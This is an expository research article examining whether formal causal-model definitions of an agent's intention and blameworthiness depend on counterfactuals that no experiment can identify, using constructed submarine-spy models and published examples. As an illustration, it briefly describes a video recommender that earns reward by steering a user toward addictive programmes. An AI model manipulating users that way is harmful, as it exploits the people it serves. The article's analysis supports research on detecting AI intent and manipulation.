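# Do causal-model definitions of an agent's intention depend on counterfactuals that no experiment can identify?

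## Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal-model definition of intention is a formal test of which results of an action an agent was aiming at and which were side effects. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several such tests, and AI safety researchers are interested in them because charges of lying or manipulation usually presuppose an intention. The tests all describe the agent's situation as a set of equations for what causes what, then compare how the agent fared with how it would have fared had it acted otherwise while some of the outcomes stayed the same. Experiments can establish much about what actions lead to, but it is less clear whether they can establish this comparison. An observer who cannot establish it cannot check the test's conclusion.

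*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that illustrates the difficulty. A video app recommends programmes and earns a reward whenever its user watches. One evening the user watches because the app has picked something addictive. On another, the user falls asleep with the app running, and the app still registers a viewing. Both evenings produce the same log, which records that a programme was shown and watched and that the app earned its reward. Yet on the first evening the app steered the user into watching, while on the second the viewing would have been registered anyway. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the log would have recorded on that same evening if the app had picked something else. Showing other programmes to other users, or to the same user on other nights, gives the frequency of viewing but not what would have happened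 on that particular evening.

### Equations, settings and interventions

The usual tool for such questions is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines it as having four components: background factors that the model doesn't explain, variables that it does, an equation for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the background factors. Each equation determines a variable's value from its causes and background factors, so all the randomness comes from the background factors. For the video app, the programme and the viewing could be explained variables, and the user's dozing off could be a background factor.

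A *setting* assigns a value to every background factor. Given a setting, the equations determine a single value for every other variable, so a setting is the formal counterpart of "that same evening".

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside by replacing its equation with a constant and leaving the other equations alone. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate how this differs from observation with a model that reports the sum of two dice and the difference between them. If someone observes a sum of two, both dice show a one, so the difference is certainly zero. If someone instead overwrites the reported sum with a two, the dice are unaffected, and the difference is zero with its usual probability of one in six. In Pearl's notation, P(O | do(D=1)) is the probability of an outcome O when someone sets the action D to 1. Any probability of this kind is an *interventional fact*, and a randomised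 experiment with enough trials can measure it.

A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would have happened in the same setting under a different action. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about causality in games*, describe Pearl's three steps for computing one. The first is to use what actually happened to work out which settings remain possible and how probable each is. The second is to intervene to change the action, and the third is to run the equations forward from the remaining settings. For example, if a microphone picked up snoring, the user is asleep in every remaining setting, and a different programme would still have produced a viewing in all of them.

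A counterfactual that contains another counterfactual is called a *nested counterfactual*. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that chooses posts for a reader. The posts affect the reader's opinions, and posts and opinions together affect clicks. One nested counterfactual is the number of clicks the default post would get if the reader had the opinions that some other post would have produced. Computing it means taking the opinion from one hypothetical run of the equations and using it in another run in the same setting, so that the other post affects clicks only through opinion. The notation R(D=0, O as under D=1) means the result R of action 0, with outcome O held at the value that action 1 would have given it in the same setting. Formal definitions of intention rely on quantities of this form.

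### Three levels, and what separates them

Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels: observation, intervention and counterfactual. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented drug whose effects look quite different at each level. The drug helps the quarter of patients who are naturally resistant to the disease and harms the rest. Doctors mostly prescribe it to people with a symptom that only resistant patients develop.

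At the level of observation, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who did not, so the drug appears to help. At the level of intervention, 25% would survive if everybody took the drug and 40% if nobody did, so on average it does harm. The counterfactual level concerns how particular groups of patients would have fared under a treatment they did not receive. Had the untreated patients taken the drug, about 2% of those who died would have lived, and about 11% of those who survived would still have survived. This suggests the doctors were prescribing well. The 2% figure cannot be measured directly in a trial, because the patients who died untreated cannot then be given the drug. Bareinboim and colleagues could calculate it because they had written the equations themselves.

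An experimenter has only data, and by the *causal hierarchy theorem*, complete knowledge at one level leaves some question at the next level open for almost every structural causal model. Two levels collapse into one if every model that matches the true one on the lower level also matches it on the upper. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has such a collapse with probability zero.

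The proof for the step from interventions to counterfactuals gives some intuition for why. If a variable responds differently to the same intervention in two settings, we can swap the two responses with some small probability. A careful swap leaves every interventional probability unchanged, but it changes which responses occur together within a single setting, which is what a counterfactual describes.

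The theorem does not by itself answer the question about intention, because it guarantees only that *some* counterfactual question stays open, and experiments may still answer the one that matters for a given verdict. It also assumes that the experimenter knows only a temporal order among the mechanisms, whereas real investigators often know more. Bareinboim and colleagues allow, too, that the levels can collapse in exceptional cases, for instance where relations are deterministic, and a good deal of the software in which people study artificial agents is deterministic or close to it. Answering the question therefore requires examining particular definitions and particular models.

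### A matched pair of models

A counterfactual is *non-identifiable* from experiments if two models can agree on the results of every experiment but disagree about the counterfactual. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which half of all patients recover whether or not they get a treatment. In one model, the treatment does nothing and a hidden coin flip decides who recovers. In the other, the treatment reverses the outcome the coin flip would otherwise produce. If a treated patient died, the patient would certainly have died without the treatment under the first model, but would certainly have lived under the second.

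The same device, with an extra variable between action and result, gives a pair suited to intention. The example does not come from a published source, but its story is based on Ward and colleagues' case of a spy who lures submarines into a minefield. D is the agent's action, 0 or 1. N is the side, east or west, where the mines lie at the start. It is set by a fair coin flip, nobody measures it, and the agent does not see it. O is an outcome, the side to which a submarine heads. R is the result the agent cares about, and R=1 means that the submarine hits a mine.

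- **Model 1.** O=N if D=1, and O=1−N if D=0. R=1 exactly when O=N.
- **Model 2.** O=N whatever the agent does. If D=1, then R=1 when O=N. If D=0, then R=1 when O≠N.

In Model 1 the agent steers the submarine towards the mines (D=1) or away from them (D=0). In Model 2 the submarine heads for the original minefield whatever the agent does, and the agent chooses whether to leave the mines in place (D=1) or move them to the other side (D=0).

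| Set from outside | Model 1, N=0 | Model 1, N=1 | Model 2, N=0 | Model 2, N=1 | Probabilities in both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D=1 | O=0, R=1 | O=1, R=1 | O=0, R=1 | O=1, R=1 | O=1 half the time; R=1 always |
| D=0 | O=1, R=0 | O=0, R=0 | O=0, R=0 | O=1, R=0 | O=1 half the time; R=0 always |
| D=1, O=0 | R=1 | R=0 | R=1 | R=0 | R=1 half the time |
| D=1, O=1 | R=0 | R=1 | R=0 | R=1 | R=1 half the time |
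| D=0, O=0 | R=1 | R=0 | R=0 | R=1 | R=1 half the time |
| D=0, O=1 | R=0 | R=1 | R=1 | R=0 | R=1 half the time |

An experimenter who cannot see N can observe only the last column, which is the same for both models. Setting O alone gives no further information, because R=1 half the time whichever action the agent chooses. Setting R doesn't help either, because neither D nor O depends on it. Nor does passive observation, because the agent acts without seeing N, so watching it choose D yields the same frequencies as setting D.

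Suppose the agent chose D=1, and the submarine went to side 1 and hit a mine. In both models, it follows that N=1. If the agent had chosen D=0, the submarine would have gone to side 0 in Model 1 but still to side 1 in Model 2. The two models therefore imply opposite answers to the same kind of question as the one about the video app.

The two models also give different values for the nested counterfactual. Under D=1, O equals N in both models. If O keeps that value while the action is switched to D=0, then R=1 in Model 1, where the result depends only on whether O equals N. In Model 2, D=0 has moved the mines to the other side, so R=0. This holds for both N=0 and N=1, so R(D=0, O as under D=1) is certain to be 1 in Model 1 and 0 in Model 2.

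In this example, a complete set of experiments on D, O and R does not constrain the probability that R(D=0, O as under D=1) equals 1. Bareinboim and colleagues note that any statement with nested counterfactuals reduces to one without nesting. Here the probability is the sum of two terms. The first is the probability that O would be 0 under D=1 and R would be 1 with D=0 and O=0. The second is the probability that O would be 1 under D=1 and R would be 1 with D=0 and O=1. Experiments give the probability of each of these events separately, which is always 1/2. They do not give the probability that both events in a term occur together, which can lie anywhere from 0 to 1/2, so the sum can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Models 1 and 2 give the two ends of that range. A third model, in which another hidden coin of adjustable bias picks between their equations, can reach every value in between.

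All of this depends on N being unobserved. If the experimenter can see where the mines were at the start, a single trial with D=0 is enough to tell the models apart, because the submarine heads away from the mines in Model 1 and towards them in Model 2. Whether a counterfactual is identifiable therefore depends on what the observer can measure. Under some conditions, discussed in a later section, experiments can identify a nested counterfactual without any new measurement.

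### Decisions, policies and reference sets

In a structural causal model, every variable is determined by an equation, so there is no variable for an agent to choose. Everitt and colleagues therefore use a *structural causal influence model*, a hybrid that they trace to the statistician Philip Dawid. It has chance variables, utility variables whose sum the agent tries to maximize, and a decision variable with no equation. The agent supplies that equation by adopting a *policy*, a rule that takes what the agent observes, and possibly some private randomness, and returns an action. Adding a policy turns the influence model into an ordinary structural causal model, in which interventions and counterfactuals have their usual meaning. An optimal policy has the highest expected utility.

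These models require the background factors to be independent of one another, but they can still include a coin that affects both O and R, because Everitt and colleagues allow some chance variables to be unobserved. If N is one of these variables and has its own background factor, the matched pair fits their format.

In Ward and colleagues' fuller version of the video app, the user is in the mood for comedy or for drama, each with probability one half, and the algorithm observes which. It can show a comedy, a drama or something addictive. The user watches anything addictive and anything that fits the mood, and the algorithm's utility is 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. Matching the user's mood and always showing addictive material are both optimal policies, while always showing comedy has an expected utility of only 1/2.

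Explaining why the algorithm chose the addictive policy requires comparing it with a *reference set*, the alternative policies the agent could have followed. Ward and colleagues take this idea from Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, who published a definition of intention in 2018. The result of the comparison depends on which policies the set includes. The addictive policy gains half a unit over always showing comedy but nothing over the mood-matching policy.

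Hammond and colleagues define the corresponding object for several agents, the *structural causal game*. Each agent has its own decisions and utilities, and a policy profile gives one policy for each agent. A profile of deterministic policies again yields a structural causal model. Hammond and colleagues also define a causal game without the deterministic equations, which supports interventions but not counterfactuals.

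One complication that games raise for intention is that agents may randomise. Assumptions about rationality may determine how often an agent takes each action, but not which background event triggers which action. Typically, infinitely many deterministic mechanisms produce the same frequencies, and the choice among them can change the answer to a counterfactual question. Hammond and colleagues propose a convention for when nothing more is known: the agent makes an independent random draw for each decision rule and each situation it might face. This makes the counterfactual computable, but the answer then depends partly on an assumption about the agent's mechanism that the frequencies of its actions could not confirm.

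The effect of an intervention also depends on who knows about it. Hammond and colleagues use a job-market game in which a worker, hard-working or lazy with equal probability, may go to university to impress a firm. If someone forces the worker to go and the firm doesn't know, the firm interprets the degree as before. If the firm learns in advance that a lottery decides who goes, a degree carries no information about temperament, and the firm's best reply is to offer everybody a job. The worker's expected payoff is then 4.25, which is 5 for the job minus an average cost of 0.75 for university. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the framework to cases in which each agent knows of some interventions but not others. Knowledge matters even with a single agent, because guaranteeing an outcome can change the agent's choice only if the agent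 learns of the guarantee before choosing.

### The agent's beliefs or the world

The equations of an influence model can represent either the agent's beliefs about its situation, called its *subjective model*, or the situation as it is. Ward and colleagues treat the first reading as standard for intention and use the second when they want to infer intentions from behaviour. A familiar philosophical example shows why beliefs come first. Louis sets out to kill his uncle, loses control of his car from nerves and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The pedestrian and the uncle are one person in the true model but two in Louis's, and few people would say that he killed his uncle intentionally.

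An agent's beliefs can also differ from the world without the agent ever being surprised. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, call an AI system *grounded* when its internal model gives the right probabilities for everything that follows from each of its possible decisions. In the matched pair, the world might be Model 2 while the agent's beliefs are Model 1, and the agent would still be perfectly grounded with respect to D, O and R. It would think it was steering the submarine when it was only leaving the mines where they lay, and no run of the game, whichever action it took, would give it reason to think otherwise. An investigator who established by some extra measurement that the world is Model 2 would still need evidence about the agent to learn which model it holds.

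The matched pair also suggests a way to test a definition of intention clause by clause. If a clause can come out differently in two models that agree on every interventional fact, no experiment on the measured variables can settle it. A clause that only compares the expected results of two actions comes out the same in Models 1 and 2, because in both models D=1 always yields R=1 and D=0 always yields R=0. A clause that holds O at the value it would have had under the other action comes out differently. One such difference proves that a clause goes beyond the experiments, but agreement between one pair of models does not prove that experiments suffice. Proving that requires writing the clause in terms of interventional facts alone.

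## Blameworthiness and intended actions

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, split moral responsibility into three components: whether the agent caused the outcome, how much blame the agent deserves for it, and what the agent intended. They take their account of causation from earlier work and define the other two. Except for the part of the blame formula that deals with cost, their measure of blame and their test for an intended action compare the expected results of different actions, which experiments can establish.

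### Epistemic states

Both definitions start from an *epistemic state*, a probability distribution and a utility function that together represent what an agent believes and wants. The distribution covers the equations as well as the background factors, since an agent may be unsure of both. The utility function assigns a number to each possible *world*, a complete list of values for the explained variables. The probabilities are from before the agent acts, so luck doesn't affect the degree of blame. A drunk driver who gets home safely has the same degree of blame as one who took the same risk and hit somebody.

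Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would sometimes measure blame with the probabilities a person ought to have had, rather than the person's own. One example is a driver who has had several beers, thinks an accident unlikely and runs over a pedestrian. Another is a doctor who honestly believes a medicine is harmless because he was too lazy to read the warning about patients with heart conditions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that people would disagree widely about what a "reasonable" person believes.

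They discuss this replacement in connection with blame, but it would give odd results for intention. Suppose getting home is worth 1 to the driver, an accident subtracts 100, and staying put is worth 0. He puts the chance of an accident at 0.001, so driving has an expected utility of 0.9. If he ought to have put it at 0.05, driving has an expected utility of −4. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, an agent intends an action only if no alternative has a higher expected utility. Driving passes this test with the driver's own probabilities but fails it with the reasonable ones, which would imply that he did not intend to drive, although he plainly did. An observer can judge his blame by studying how often drunk drivers crash, but needs evidence about what he believed to judge his intention.

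### The degree of blameworthiness

The formula for blame compares the action the agent took, *a*, with an alternative, *a′*. The first ingredient, written δ, is how much more probable the bad outcome is under *a* than under *a′*, or zero if it is no more probable. The second is a discount for how much more *a′* would have cost:

blame for *a* relative to *a′* = δ × (S − max(c(*a′*) − c(*a*), 0)) / S

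Here c is the expected cost of an action, and S is a number larger than the cost of any available action. Whoever is judging chooses S, and a larger S gives cost less weight. The degree of blameworthiness for the outcome is the highest value for any alternative action.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate δ with a lever. If the agent does not pull it, six people die. If the agent pulls it, five still die, but the sixth dies with a probability of only 0.2. Suppose pulling has zero cost and the agent does not pull. For each of the five deaths, δ is 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent bears no blame. For the sixth, δ is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. An agent who makes a poor choice is therefore to blame only for the bad results that a different choice would have made less likely.

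The discount covers cases like Bob's, where he could save Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob does nothing and Tom dies. Here δ is 1, but few people would blame him. If doing nothing costs 0, dying costs 9 and S is 10, his degree of blame is 1 × (10 − 9)/10 = 0.1.

Leaving cost aside, the formula depends only on interventional facts, because δ is the difference between P(outcome | do(*a*)) and P(outcome | do(*a′*)). It doesn't depend on how the outcomes of the two actions are paired within a single setting. In the lever case, δ also happens to equal the probability that pulling the lever would have saved the sixth person on that occasion, because he dies in every setting if the lever is left alone.

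The two quantities can differ, as they do in the matched pair of submarine models. In both models, δ for heading east is 0, although switching the action would have turned the submarine round in Model 1 but not in Model 2. Experiments can measure δ because it does not depend on this difference.

### Outcomes that would have happened anyway

Ignoring the single occasion causes a problem when something else would have brought about the outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a well-known case by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Black wants Jones to kill Smith and watches to see whether Jones poisons Smith's drink. If Jones doesn't, Black will persuade him to shoot Smith instead. Jones knows nothing for certain about Black's plans and poisons the drink of his own accord. If Jones's epistemic state makes Black's success certain, Smith dies whatever Jones does, so δ is 0 and Jones has no blame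 for a death he intended.

They defend this result with a more realistic version. Jones votes for Smith, and the army will declare Smith the winner if he loses. Suppose Jones's vote decides the count and voting either way would be no burden to him. If the army would succeed with probability p, Smith is certain to take office if Jones votes for him and takes office with probability p if Jones does not. Jones's degree of blame for Smith's taking office is therefore 1 − p, or 0.1 if p is 0.9 and 0.01 if p is 0.99. It reaches 0 only if the army is certain to succeed, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think such certainty would be unreasonable.

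Causation and blameworthiness give different answers in Frankfurt's case. On the definition of causation that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner adopt, the poisoning caused Smith's death, because Smith would have lived if Jones had not poisoned the drink and Black had still not intervened. This test is a counterfactual about one setting, since it changes what Jones did while holding Black's inaction at its actual value. When Black is certain to succeed, the poisoning causes the death with probability 1, but the degree of blameworthiness is 0.

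The contrast matters because *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes this degree of blameworthiness as the expectation of an actual-causation quantity. Such an expectation would be 1 in Frankfurt's case. The description fits the *degree of blame* that Chockler and Halpern introduced in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), which is the expected degree of responsibility. A voter's degree of responsibility depends on how many other votes would have to change before the voter's own became decisive. It is 1 in a 6–5 vote and 1/6 in an 11–0 vote. A voter who was sure the result would be 11–0 therefore has a degree of blame of 1/6 under Chockler and Halpern's definition, but a degree of blameworthiness of 0 under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's.

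Some philosophers think that zero is the wrong answer in such cases. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) discusses two assassins whose bullets pierce the victim's heart at the same moment. Neither could have prevented the death, but Beckers considers each clearly responsible. The example comes from Braham and van Hees, who compare actions by how probable it is that each would *cause* the outcome, not by how probable the outcome is. Beckers combines the two comparisons, so that an agent should first minimise the probability of the outcome and then, where possible, the probability of causing it.

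Applying any theory that uses the probability of causing something requires knowing whether the action causes it in each setting, and experiments may not determine this. Suppose an action causes an outcome if the other action would have prevented it in the same setting. Then the probability that D=1 causes the submarine to head east is 1/2 in Model 1 and 0 in Model 2, although every experiment has the same distribution of results in both models.

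Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, avoid this difficulty when the outcome depends on several agents. They imagine 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each is nearly certain that ten others will, so each overfishes, and each has a degree of blame close to 0. Friedenberg and Halpern instead assess the group. They compare the probability that the fish die out as things stand with the probability if the fishermen had coordinated, and discount the difference by the cost of coordinating. They then divide the group's blame among its members with the Shapley value, a standard game-theory rule for sharing a joint result. Because the comparison is again between two probabilities, an investigator would not have to know what any one fisherman caused, though it might be hard to estimate what coordination would have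 achieved.

### Intended actions

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner distinguish intending an action from intending one of its outcomes, which needs a more complicated definition. An agent intended an action if the agent performed it, at least one other action was available, and no alternative had higher expected utility.

An epileptic's seizure is not an intended action, because the definition requires that the agent have an alternative. In an example from Donald Davidson, a climber realises that he could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion, and the thought upsets him so much that he loses his grip. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that by then he had no other option, so he did not let go intentionally. Whether someone with a gun to his head acts intentionally depends on whether the model includes refusing and being shot as an option. No experiment can settle that modelling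 choice, because it concerns which actions to count as available.

The utility comparison also explains the case of Louis and his uncle. Given his beliefs, Louis would have preferred not to hit the pedestrian, so he did not intend to. But the test assumes that agents maximise expected utility, and it can go wrong when they don't. According to this definition, a smoker who believes that not smoking would be better but lights a cigarette anyway did not intend to smoke.

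Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's comparison depends only on the expected utility of each action taken separately. It looks counterfactual because they subtract the utility of the alternative from the utility of the chosen action in each setting, and then average the differences. But the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. An agent who wants the submarine to hit a mine and chooses D=1 therefore intended to do so in both models of the matched pair.

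### The cost of acting otherwise

The cost term is harder to measure. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first choose some *action-cost variables*, which describe features such as how difficult, dangerous or upsetting an action is. In each setting, they start with the world as it would be by default and change only the cost variables, giving them the values that the action would have produced. The action itself keeps its default value, so any lost utility comes through the cost variables. The cost is this lost utility averaged over settings, and it is a nested counterfactual.

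The matched pair shows what can go wrong. In this constructed version, the spy has a brother aboard the submarine, so his utility is −1 if it hits a mine (R=1) and 0 otherwise. If the submarine gets through, it sinks a ferry. The spy chooses D=0, the default in every setting, and the ferry sinks. Under D=1 the submarine would always have hit a mine and the ferry would have survived, so δ is 1. The cost variable is O, the side the submarine heads toward, and S is 2.

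| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility by default (D=0) | 0 | 0 |
| Utility with D=0 and O as under D=1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cost of D=1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cost of D=0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blame for D=0 | 1 × (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 | 1 × (2 − 0)/2 = 1 |

In Model 1, D=1 would have harmed the brother by steering the submarine towards the mines, so the loss runs through O. In Model 2, the submarine's heading is the same either way, and D=1 would have harmed him by leaving the mines where they were. Experiments show that D=1 lowers the spy's expected utility by 1 in both models, but not how much of the loss runs through O. Blame in Model 1 is 1 − 1/S, which approaches 0 as S approaches 1, while blame in Model 2 is always 1.

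The result also holds for the shorter version of the definition that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) presented at the AAAI conference. In that version, the cost is the absolute utility of the altered world in a single setting, with no averaging, but the figures in the table are the same.

Replacing the spy's probabilities with reasonable ones does not help either. Someone who assigns probability p to Model 1 and 1 − p to Model 2 would calculate a cost of p for D=1 and a degree of blame of 1 − p/2 for the spy. No experiment on the measured variables favours one value of p over another, so a judge cannot use such experiments to correct the spy's beliefs.

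Defenders of the formula can reply that cost is usually simpler than this. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, each action has a fixed cost. A philanthropist loses one unit of utility in overhead by running either of two programmes, and a job-seeker loses one unit by working. If the cost variable depends only on the action, affects nothing else and enters utility as a separate term, the default cancels out of the formula, and the difference in cost between two actions is the difference between their fixed amounts. Two models that predict the same results for every experiment must then give the same degree of blame. Friedenberg and Halpern go further and treat c(*a*) as the expected cost that the agent ascribes to each action, without deriving it from a causal model.

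A more careful modeller could use R instead of O as the cost variable, so that D=1 costs 1 and the spy's degree of blame is 0.5 in both models. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not require that choice. They leave the selection partly to the modeller, subject to two conditions. Setting the cost variables to the values that an action would produce must never raise utility above its default level, and leaving some of them out must never increase the action's calculated cost. With D=0 as the default, O satisfies both conditions in both models. With D=1 as the default, it still satisfies them in Model 2 but not in Model 1, where the heading that D=0 would have produced saves the brother. In that case, experiments cannot establish whether O qualifies as a cost variable.

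## Intending to affect an outcome

Most actions have several results, and an agent who intended the action need not have intended all of them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner distinguish aims from side effects by starting from the idea that an agent intended to affect an outcome if it would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) had earlier applied much the same idea to influence diagrams in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*.

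### From one motive to several

In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is about to have lunch with Sibella. For Louis, Rufus's death has a utility of 100, Sibella's death 0, and prison −200. If he is sure that nobody will catch him, planting the bomb has a utility of 100 and not planting it has a utility of 0.

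If Rufus were going to die of a heart attack anyway, Louis would get his 100 without the bomb and would have no reason to plant it. If Sibella were going to die anyway, he would get 0 without the bomb and 100 with it, so he would still plant it. Louis therefore intended to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

Now suppose that each death is worth 50 to him. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would get 50 without the bomb and 100 with it, so he would still plant it. The same is true if Sibella were going to die anyway. So the simple test implies that he intended neither death, although he wanted both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by fixing several outcomes at once. If both deaths were certain, Louis would get 100 either way, and the bomb would gain him nothing. Under their definition, he intended each death because each belongs to a set of outcomes that together account for his choice.

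Allowing sets of outcomes can make side effects count as intended. If Louis cares only about whether Rufus dies, making both deaths certain removes his reason to plant the bomb, so the pair of deaths passes the test even though Sibella's is a side effect. The *minimality clause* requires that no smaller set pass. Rufus's death passes by itself, so the clause excludes the pair.

The clause has to cover every smaller set. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) restates it to cover only the smaller sets that contain the outcome in question. For Sibella's death, the only such set is her death alone, and Louis would still act if that were certain. Under this version, the pair would count as minimal, and Louis would have intended to kill her after all.

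### The inequality

In the full definition, an agent who does *a* intends to affect a set of outcome variables O if some set O′ that contains O meets two conditions:

(a) E[U(*a*)] ≤ max E[U(*a′*, **O′ as under *a***)], where the maximum is over actions *a′* in the reference set;

(b) no strict subset of O′ meets condition (a).

U is the agent's utility, and E is the average over the settings the agent considers possible, weighted by the agent's probabilities. The left side is the expected utility of *a*, the action the agent took. The right side is the expected utility of the best alternative when the outcomes in O′ keep the values they would have had under *a*. If the right side is at least as large, the agent had no reason to prefer *a* apart from its effect on O′.

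The part in bold is a nested counterfactual. The right side minus the left is what statisticians call a natural direct effect. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that analyse data, notes that a causal graph can make an action's average effect identifiable without making the natural direct effect identifiable.

One part of condition (b) needs no counterfactual. The empty set is a strict subset of O′, and when nothing is fixed, condition (a) only compares the expected utilities of two actions. Condition (b) therefore requires *a* to be strictly better than every action in the reference set. An intended action only has to be at least as good as the alternatives, so an agent who is indifferent between *a* and some reference action can intend *a* without intending to affect anything by it.

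Condition (a) also requires utilities for combinations of outcomes that may never occur. In Ashton's example, the owner of a plane puts a bomb on board to collect the insurance. The payout gives him a utility of 100, going shopping instead gives him 1, and he loses some utility if the passengers die. The test compares the bombing with a world in which he goes shopping, the plane lands safely and the insurer pays anyway. That world has a utility of 101, more than the bombing, so by this test he intended to collect the payout. Ashton asks whether the owner should get the utility of a payout in an impossible situation. The objection matters for measurement too, because ordinary choices may not reveal how an agent values a world that none of its actions could bring about.

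Checking minimality also takes a lot of work, since a set of ten outcomes has 1,023 strict subsets. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that the general problem is computationally intractable, but they expect few outcomes to matter in practice.

### Choosing the reference set

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not always compare an action with all its alternatives, and the example of the philanthropist shows why. Daniel values each school and each clinic he supports at 1. Programme 1 supports five schools and four clinics, and programme 2 supports two schools and five clinics. Each programme has an overhead of 1, and doing nothing is worth 0. He chooses programme 1, which is worth 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. The table shows what the alternatives are worth when some results are held fixed at what they would be under programme 1.

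| Results kept from programme 1 | Programme 2 | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Five schools | 9 | 5 |
| Four clinics | 5 | 4 |
| Both | 8 | 9 |

If the reference set contains both alternatives, fixing the schools is enough, because programme 2 is then worth 9. Fixing the clinics is not enough, and the pair is not minimal because the schools alone are enough. The definition therefore implies that Daniel intended to support schools but not clinics, which seems wrong for someone who values them equally. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, fixing either result alone does not raise the value of doing nothing to 8, but fixing both does, so the definition implies that he intended to support both.

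Doing nothing is often the natural comparison, but not always. In another of their examples, an agent can save George, save both Tom and Jim, or do nothing. Each life is worth 10, any rescue subtracts 1 for the trouble, and saving Tom and Jim would also ruin a pair of new shoes, which subtracts 10.5. The agent saves George, which is worth 9, rather than Tom and Jim, which would be worth 8.5. If the only comparison is doing nothing, the agent intended only to save George. If the reference set also includes saving Tom and Jim, the agent also intended to keep the shoes intact, because that rescue would be worth 19 if the shoes were safe.

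Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the comparison include actions that are appropriate from various viewpoints, such as the default or the socially best action, and accept that people may disagree about which actions those are. An experiment that measures what each alternative leads to still cannot determine which alternatives belong in the comparison.

### The verdict on the submarine spy

The two constructed submarine models have only two actions, D=0 and D=1, so the reference set for D=1 can only be D=0. The spy wants the submarine to hit a mine, so the spy's utility equals R, and it chooses D=1. Suppose one spy believes Model 1, in which D steers the submarine, and another believes Model 2, in which D determines whether the mines stay where they are.

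| Expected utility | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| D=1 | 1 | 1 |
| D=0 | 0 | 0 |
| D=0, O as under D=1 | 1 | 0 |
| D=0, R as under D=1 | 1 | 1 |

In Model 1, fixing the submarine's heading, O, makes D=0 as good as D=1, and fixing nothing does not. The set containing only O is therefore minimal, and the spy intends to affect O. In Model 2, the submarine has the same heading under either action, so fixing O changes nothing and D=0 is still worth 0. Fixing O and R together makes D=0 as good as D=1, but fixing R alone is enough, so the pair is not minimal. The spy in Model 2 intends to affect R, whether the submarine hits a mine, but not its heading.

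Both verdicts are sensible, since one spy steers the submarine and the other doesn't. But the verdict about O depends on the table entry with O fixed, which is the only entry an investigator can't learn even by doing every possible experiment on D, O and R.

The example is less extreme if D=1 lowers the spy's payoff by 0.2. Suppose also that the spy gives probability *p* to Model 1 and 1 − *p* to Model 2. D=1 is then worth 0.8, and D=0 with the heading fixed is worth *p* on average, so the spy intends to affect the heading if and only if *p* is at least 0.8. Spies with *p* of 0.7 and 0.9 would expect the same results from every experiment and choose the same action, but only the second would have intended to affect where the submarine went.

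### Intending a particular value

Affecting an outcome is less specific than aiming for a particular result. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death if the operation fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a definition of intending to bring about a particular value *o* of O, which has three clauses:

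- the agent intends to affect O by doing *a*;
- O takes the value *o* under *a* in at least one setting that the agent considers possible;
- no other value that O could take under *a* has a higher expected utility when O is set to it.

The clause about possibility depends only on whether P(O=*o* | do(*a*)) is greater than zero, which is an interventional fact. One trial can show that a value is possible, but no finite number of trials can prove that one is impossible.

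The last clause is also interventional, because it compares the expected utility of setting O to *o* with that of setting O to another value. The formula in the 2018 paper has the same value on both sides, which must be a slip, since the accompanying explanation makes the comparison clear. Ward and colleagues restate the formula with a different value on each side. They also keep the agent's policy in place while setting O, whereas the 2018 formula does not set the action. An experimenter could carry out either version.

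For the spy in Model 1, both headings are possible under D=1, and setting the heading to either side leads to a hit half the time. Because the two values tie, by the definition the spy intends to bring about a heading to side 0 and also a heading to side 1, wherever the mines are. This is odd, because the spy wants the submarine to go to whichever side has the mines. The definition gives this result because none of its three clauses refers to the setting in which the agent acted. Ward and colleagues criticise the definition partly on these grounds, and their own definition applies to outcomes in particular settings.

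On the other hand, a definition that leaves out the actual setting allows an agent to intend an outcome that does not occur. Ashton counts this as a strength, since the law also punishes failed attempts.

The table lists the clauses of all three 2018 definitions concerning intention and shows how they apply to the spy who chooses D=1, with the agent's utilities and the reference set taken as given.

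| Clause | What settles it | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intended action** | | | |
| The agent did *a* and had an alternative | Observation and a list of available actions | Holds | Holds |
| No alternative has a higher expected utility | Interventional facts | Holds | Holds |
| **Intending to affect O** | | | |
| *a* is strictly better than every reference action | Interventional facts | Holds | Holds |
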